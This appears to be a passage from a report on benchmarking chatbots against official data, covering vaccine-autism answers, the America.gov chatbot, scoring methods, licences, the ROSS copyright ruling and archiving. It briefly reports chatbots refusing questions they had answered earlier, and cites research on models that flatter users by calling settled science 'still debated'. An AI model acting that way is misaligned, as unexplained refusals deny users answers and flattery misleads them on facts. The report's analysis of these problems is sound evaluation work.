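There is little evidence on this. In October 2026, the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Health Incentives and Behavioral Economics (CHIBE) asked ChatGPT a series of questions about the measles vaccine. *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (Ross, 2026) reports that the chatbot said the best available evidence shows the vaccine does not cause autism. ChatGPT also cited the CDC's recommendation of two doses, but its answer on autism differed from the agency's general statement.

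Ross calls the test informal and doesn't name the model version. The question was also easy. Even on its revised page, the CDC acknowledges strong evidence of no association between autism and the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, though it stresses that the evidence is observational. A question about the hepatitis B or whooping cough vaccine would have better tested whether the new text had affected the model.

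Two larger tests can't show the effect of the change. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions* reports that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 all rejected eleven common myths, but all three came out before November 2025, so they had learned from the older CDC page. Tiller and colleagues put 50 health questions to each of five chatbots in February 2025. Two experts rated 49.6% of the replies as problematic, according to HealthDay (2026), although the chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer (BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* gives the breakdown). Repeating those questions with current models, with and without web search, would show whether the CDC's new text has begun to appear in answers. Search probably matters more than training here, because a chatbot that looks up "CDC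 vaccines autism" will find the new page at once, while years of older text still dominate the training data.

A chatbot limited to official sources is less likely to contradict official figures. The White House launched one, America.gov, on 29 September 2026, promising answers "only from official government sources". In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder (2026) asked it 37 questions for CBS News on autism, vaccines and other subjects, and judged some of the answers right and some wrong. Gounder points out that its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs.

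### Official source or best evidence

Benchmark builders have two ways to score such questions. They can reward agreement with the official source or agreement with the best available evidence.

Scoring against the official source lets anyone check the result. A reader can open the page, compare the two answers and reach the same verdict as the benchmark's builder, whatever either of them thinks about vaccines. The method also works for thousands of questions at once, and it keeps the builder, who may be an AI company with a product to sell or a researcher with strong opinions, from deciding what is true.

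Nor does following official data mean following politicians. On its first day, America.gov used BLS figures to contradict President Trump's claim that grocery prices had fallen far below their level under President Biden, according to Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*. Asked about a claim that tens of thousands of farms had gone bankrupt under Biden, the chatbot replied that there were 139 Chapter 12 bankruptcies in 2023. (Chapter 12 is a procedure for family farmers, and farms can also use other kinds of bankruptcy, so 139 is not the total, but the gap is far too wide for that to rescue the claim.)

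The same chatbot also shows how easily access to official facts can change. It refused the grocery question that afternoon and answered such questions again by the evening. *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that on 30 September the chatbot would no longer discuss fraud in the 2020 election, although it still contradicted the president on inflation. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) found that some users got answers while others got refusals. Legum blames the administration, but The Straits Times found it unclear whether anyone had changed the settings, and chatbots' answers vary at random.

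The case against official scoring is that it rewards a model for repeating a falsehood. It counts 10.8% as the right answer for Argentina's inflation in 2012, and a model that gives 25.6% is marked wrong. On 19 November 2025, it would have reversed the gold answer on autism without any new evidence, because one official ordered an edit. Developers who trained models to do well on the benchmark would be training them to follow such edits.

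Scoring by the best evidence avoids this and is closer to what users want. Some graders already work this way. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), on models that flatter their users, gives the example of a user who asks how vaccines cause autism. The grading guide rewards a reply that explains the scientific consensus that there is no link, and marks down one that calls the science "complex and still debated", because that treats a settled question as open.

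This approach needs a judge, and the choice of judge can decide the result. The health department also appeals to evidence. It justified the CDC's new page with a law on the quality of federal information, and Nixon called the change a commitment to "gold standard science". Kennedy has argued that AI will free Americans from having to trust experts, but the bioethicist Zeke Emanuel replied that AI "aggregates the information we have in the medical literature", so its users get medical expertise after all (Perrone (2026), *RFK Jr.'s embrace of AI confounds some MAHA allies and medical experts*). A rule to "follow the evidence" would not, by itself, resolve their disagreement.

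Expert judges are also expensive and fallible. Two experts can rate 250 replies, but not the tens of thousands in a large benchmark. Expert consensus has sometimes been wrong, and a model that was right before the experts were would lose points.

The builder can limit the judge's discretion by fixing the criteria in advance. The sixth check above contains three: a warning from the agency, a formal finding by another body, and agreement among independent measurements. Argentina's figures meet all three. The CDC's statement on autism meets the last two, if the WHO review counts as a finding. India's death count meets only the last, and only when used to answer a question about the pandemic's full toll. These criteria would also protect official figures from casual doubt, since a politician's complaint about a jobs report would meet none of them.

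Applying the official-source rule also requires judgement, because someone has to choose the source. For autism, the CDC and the WHO are both official, and the answer counted as correct depends on which one the evaluator uses.

### Naming the body and the date

A third option is to ask what a named body reported on a named date. This gives each of the four cases a definite answer, as it does for questions about revised job figures.

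| Question | Gold answer |
|---|---|
| What annual inflation rate did INDEC report for December 2012? | 10.8% |
| How many COVID-19 deaths had India's government recorded by 31 December 2021? | About 481,000 |
| How many excess deaths did the WHO estimate for India in May 2022, for 2020 and 2021 together? | About 4.7 million |
| What all-items price index had BLS published for October 2025 by the end of that year? | None |
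| What was the CDC's position on vaccines and autism on 1 November 2025? | Studies show no link |
| What was its position on 1 December 2025? | Studies have not ruled out a link |

Nobody has to decide who is right, but the benchmark's builder needs a saved copy of each page because the CDC's web address now leads only to the new text. The last two questions are also useful because they test whether a model knows that the agency changed its position and when.

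The choice of official body still affects what the test measures. A question set that asked only about INDEC and the CDC would reward a model that knew only the official account. Pairing each disputed source with another, as the table does for India, reduces this problem.

Pairing doesn't show how a model answers someone who asks in ordinary words. Asked "How high was inflation in Argentina in 2012?", one model might answer 10.8% and another about 25%. A third might give 10.8% as the official rate, add that independent estimates were about 25%, and mention the IMF's censure. All three might answer the question about INDEC correctly and get the same score, although the first model's reply would mislead the user. Similarly, a test of what the CDC published on a certain day can't measure how well a model answers a parent who wants to know whether vaccines cause autism.

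Measuring how a model handles disputed official figures takes a separate set of plain questions about them, with a checklist for each. For Argentina, a grader could check whether the reply gives the independent estimate, says the official 10.8% is disputed if it cites that figure, and says who disputed it. The set needs its own score because few readers would notice its effect on an overall one. If 20 questions in a benchmark of 1,000 concern disputed figures, a model that repeats every official falsehood would lose at most two percentage points compared with one that repeats none.

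## Licences and continued access to official data

A benchmark builder who asks what an agency had published on a certain date needs a saved copy of the publication, and needs permission to share it. Most official data come with permissive terms, but some of the sources used in the tests above do not.

### Copying, rewriting and publishing

A benchmark builder downloads a table or text, rewrites parts of it as questions, publishes them with answers, and lets others use the set, perhaps to train models. If copyright protects the source, the copyright owner controls copying, adaptation and publication. Builders can pass on only the permission they have. If a source's licence forbids commercial use, a free licence on the benchmark does not entitle a company to train on the passages copied into it.

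Copyright does not protect facts, so anyone can write a benchmark question about the 2020 census count. The US Supreme Court held in 1991, in a case about a telephone directory, that copyright in a collection of facts covers only an original selection or arrangement. A benchmark with numbers for answers therefore carries much less copyright risk than one that reprints long passages.

The European Union and the United Kingdom also have a 15-year database right. Anyone who invests substantially in collecting, checking or presenting data can stop others from taking a substantial part of it, even if every entry is a fact. EU law bars public bodies from using this right to block the reuse of data covered by the EU's open-data rules. The right therefore matters most when a benchmark builder takes official figures from a company's database instead of from the statistical office.

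### The terms for each source

| Source | Terms | What a builder should watch for |
|---|---|---|
| US federal statistics, laws and court opinions | No US copyright | Other people's material on the same pages |
| NIST's standard reference data | The government may claim copyright | Copying a whole table |
| UK statistics and gov.uk guidance | Open Government Licence | Crediting the source |
| UK court judgments | Open Justice Licence | A separate licence for bulk analysis |
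| World Bank open data | Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 | Crediting sources and noting changes |
| WHO's ICD-11 | Creative Commons licence without adaptations | Permission for any adapted version |
| CPT procedure codes | Owned by the American Medical Association | A licence from the association |

American law does not give copyright to work that federal employees produce as part of their jobs. This rule covers the employment figures and the census tables, but not everything on a government website. Drug companies, for example, write the labels that the FDA approves, so the labels in *FDARxBench* are not federal works.

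In 1968, Congress exempted NIST's standard reference data from the usual limits on copyright in government works. Under the U.S. Code's *United States copyright and renewal rights* (2024), the Secretary of Commerce may secure copyright in these data. NIST has 49 free standard reference databases and 14 that it charges for, and it uses copyright partly to stop people from altering or misrepresenting the data. An older NIST page, *Public Law*, forbids any reproduction without permission, but NIST has marked the page as possibly out of date.

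The table of physical constants is one of these databases. The 1968 exception lifts only the ban on government copyright, so it gives no reason to think that individual facts, such as the value of the gravitational constant, can be copyrighted. A quiz on 50 constants should be safe, but someone who republishes the whole table with its notes should ask NIST first.

Britain's Open Government Licence lets people copy, adapt and sell official material as long as they credit the source. It covers most of gov.uk, so Majithia and colleagues could publish the questions they built from the site's guidance.

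British court judgments have stricter terms. According to The National Archives' *When you need permission*, anyone can read, quote or download them one at a time, and build them into a commercial product, without applying. "Computational analysis", which includes text mining, extracting data in bulk and training AI models on the judgments, needs a separate licence. Applying for one is free.

Dahl and colleagues sampled 15,000 American court decisions for their test. A British version that used software to extract the judge and outcome from thousands of judgments would need the separate licence, but a lawyer could read 200 judgments and write a question about each without one. The restriction therefore affects large automated benchmarks most, though official records are otherwise well suited to them.

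The World Bank recommends the Creative Commons Attribution licence for official data, which requires users to credit the provider and the provider's own sources, and to document any changes. The Bank regards even a new label as a significant change. Its example is Google's Data Commons, which credited the Bank with a "Gini Index of Economic Activity of a Population in Nigeria", although the Bank's catalogue calls the indicator only "Gini Index". By that standard, *WorldBench*, whose gold answers are three-year averages of World Bank figures, has to explain the averaging, which is good practice anyway. The Bank concedes that such conditions are hard to enforce.

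WHO's licence for ICD-11 allows people to copy and share the classification but not to distribute adapted versions. A benchmark question that asks for the cholera code is hardly an adaptation, but a simplified or newly translated list clearly is. Rewriting every entry as a sentence for training falls in between, so a builder who wants to publish the result should ask WHO. The United States made ICD-10-CM, an adaptation of ICD-10, with WHO's permission.

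The CPT procedure codes are the most restricted, although American hospitals need them to bill Medicare. A researcher would need the American Medical Association's permission to publish the CPT part of the Mount Sinai test with its official descriptions.

### Public rulings and private summaries

A legal research case shows how AI developers can receive public records as part of a private product. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, an online service that publishes court opinions with headnotes, which are short summaries of each opinion's legal points. The opinions are free for anyone to use, but Thomson Reuters claims copyright in the headnotes, which Westlaw's editors write.

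ROSS Intelligence, a startup, built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from about ten million public judicial opinions. To train it, ROSS hired a company that wrote about 25,000 memos. Each memo had a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, which the writers graded great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers based many of the questions on Westlaw headnotes, and the "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

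These memos look like a benchmark for a search system, with a question, candidate passages and a grade for each passage. Anyone who builds a legal benchmark from an annotated database could copy the same material without thinking of it as copying, because the underlying rulings are public.

On September 29, 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled against ROSS in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the three judges, called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and held that 2,243 headnotes were original enough for copyright. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) explains that the editors had chosen which legal point each headnote would cover and how much background it needed. None of the 2,243 headnotes repeated a judge's exact words, so the court did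 not decide whether copyright protects headnotes that do.

The court also held that the copying was not fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, goes through the four factors that courts weigh:

- **Purpose.** Westlaw uses headnotes to help people find law, and ROSS used them to build a product that does the same. The court found that training a model in between made little difference.
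- **Nature of the work.** The headnotes were published and mostly factual, which slightly favoured ROSS.
- **Amount.** ROSS argued that it had taken only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. The court replied that ROSS had needed none of them, because the opinions were free.
- **Market.** ROSS was building a substitute for Westlaw, and some law firms had switched.

The 0.08% equals about 22,000 headnotes, roughly ten times the 2,243 in the ruling, so it presumably includes every headnote that the memo writers used. By either count, the small share was no defence. ROSS had used headnotes because they made questions easier to write, and the court answered that "ease is not a justification for copying". A benchmark builder who copied text to save time would be making the same argument.

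An academic test would still have a stronger fair use defence than ROSS did. It measures models and does not compete with Westlaw, so the purpose and market factors could both favour it. A company that copied headnotes into a test set and used it to improve its own legal search tool would be in a position much closer to ROSS's. Writing the questions from the court opinions instead of the headnotes avoids the problem altogether.

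Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies copyright protection to wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways, because protecting the wording would in effect protect the idea. The objection is somewhat persuasive for headnotes, since Westlaw tells its editors to stay close to the court's language and to use no more than 800 characters where possible. But 800 characters is more than 100 words, which is enough to make the same point in many ways.

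The ruling does not settle whether companies may train chatbots on copyrighted text. Montgomery-Reeves noted that ROSS's system was not generative, meaning that it returned existing passages and wrote nothing new. Copyright lawyers still expect the reasoning to come up in the pending suits against AI companies, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), published by a group that represents copyright owners, argues that the fair use analysis should worry companies being sued over generative AI.

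Much will depend on how judges describe a chatbot's purpose. If they ask what the finished product does, as the Third Circuit did, a chatbot that answers legal questions might look like a rival to Westlaw, while one that also writes poems and computer code is harder to compare. The decision could also change, because ROSS, which closed its service in 2021, has asked all the judges of the Third Circuit to rehear the case, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

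### Open answers and secret questions

Open licences make official data easy to use in a benchmark, but they also let AI companies download the same data, so the answers are public. A benchmark's developer can keep the questions private and forbid training on their wording, but cannot forbid training on the underlying figures, such as those from the World Bank.

Hiding the questions therefore protects a test less than hiding which tables they come from. Suppose a test draws equally on 20 official tables, and a model gets 30% of the figures right in any official table, or 95% if it has been trained on that table. If the developer knows the list and trains on all 20 tables, the model scores 95%, although it still gets only 30% right on other official tables. If the developer doesn't know the list and happens to train on two of the 20, the model scores 36.5%, much closer to its accuracy on tables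 it wasn't trained on.

Keeping a test's source tables secret can conflict with the duty to credit them. Under the Creative Commons licence, that duty begins when the builder shares the material, so a test has to name its tables only if it is published. One solution is to publish a list of 200 tables and test models on a changing selection of 20. A developer could train a model on all 200, but the model could then answer questions about 200 official tables correctly, which is useful in itself.

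Private questions can also leak during testing, because testing a company's model normally means sending the questions to its servers, and only an agreement prevents the company from keeping them. Only unreleased figures, which forecasting tests use, are secret from everyone outside the statistical office.

### Sources that stop

An open licence gives people the right to keep what an agency has published but does not require the agency to publish more. The World Bank notes that under typical open licences, a provider can change or discontinue a dataset with or without notice.

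The DHS Program, whose health survey supplies most of the Nigerian answers in *NaijaFacts*, lost its American funding in 2025. Software can still fetch figures from the programme's database. The answers to existing questions also remain valid, because the loss of funding does not change the fertility rate that the survey found for 2024.

Nigeria's last two surveys were in 2018 and 2024, so at the same pace the next one would fall around 2030. If nobody pays for it, benchmarks will then have no new figure for testing newer models, and those models will have had more years to learn the 2024 figure.

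International databases can hide the gap left when surveys stop. The World Bank's fertility series draws partly on projections, so it can still show a number for every year. Software that fetches gold answers from the series would not detect that an estimate had replaced a measurement. A benchmark builder can guard against this by saving the source listed for each value and dropping the question when that source changes.

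### What archives can repair

A saved copy preserves the earlier version of a page that changes while its address stays the same, as the CDC's page on vaccines and autism did. The Internet Archive, a non-profit library, keeps dated copies of many web pages, and a benchmark builder can also save the file. The record should include the date, the address and the licence in force that day, because licence terms change too. A checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents, lets anyone confirm later that the copy has not changed.

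Web archives work less well for databases. They store pages, but a database returns results only in response to a query, and an archived search form no longer works. Benchmark builders therefore have to save both the query and the file it returned.

Statistical offices and survey programmes often release survey records about individuals only to people who agree not to pass them on, so a researcher may hold a complete copy without being free to share it. If the programme's own service closes, other researchers can still look up the published totals but cannot recalculate them from the records.

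Keeping old versions can also conflict with the licence. The National Archives' *Open Justice Licence v1.0* requires people to use the current version of a judgment. This is reasonable because a court may correct a judgment or remove a name to protect a child or a witness, and a benchmark that kept the earlier text would still reveal the name. Benchmark builders who use British judgments should check for new versions before each release and replace or delete questions whose source has changed.

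An archive cannot fill a gap like the missing price index for October 2025, and a saved copy still contains every mistake that the statistical office later corrects.
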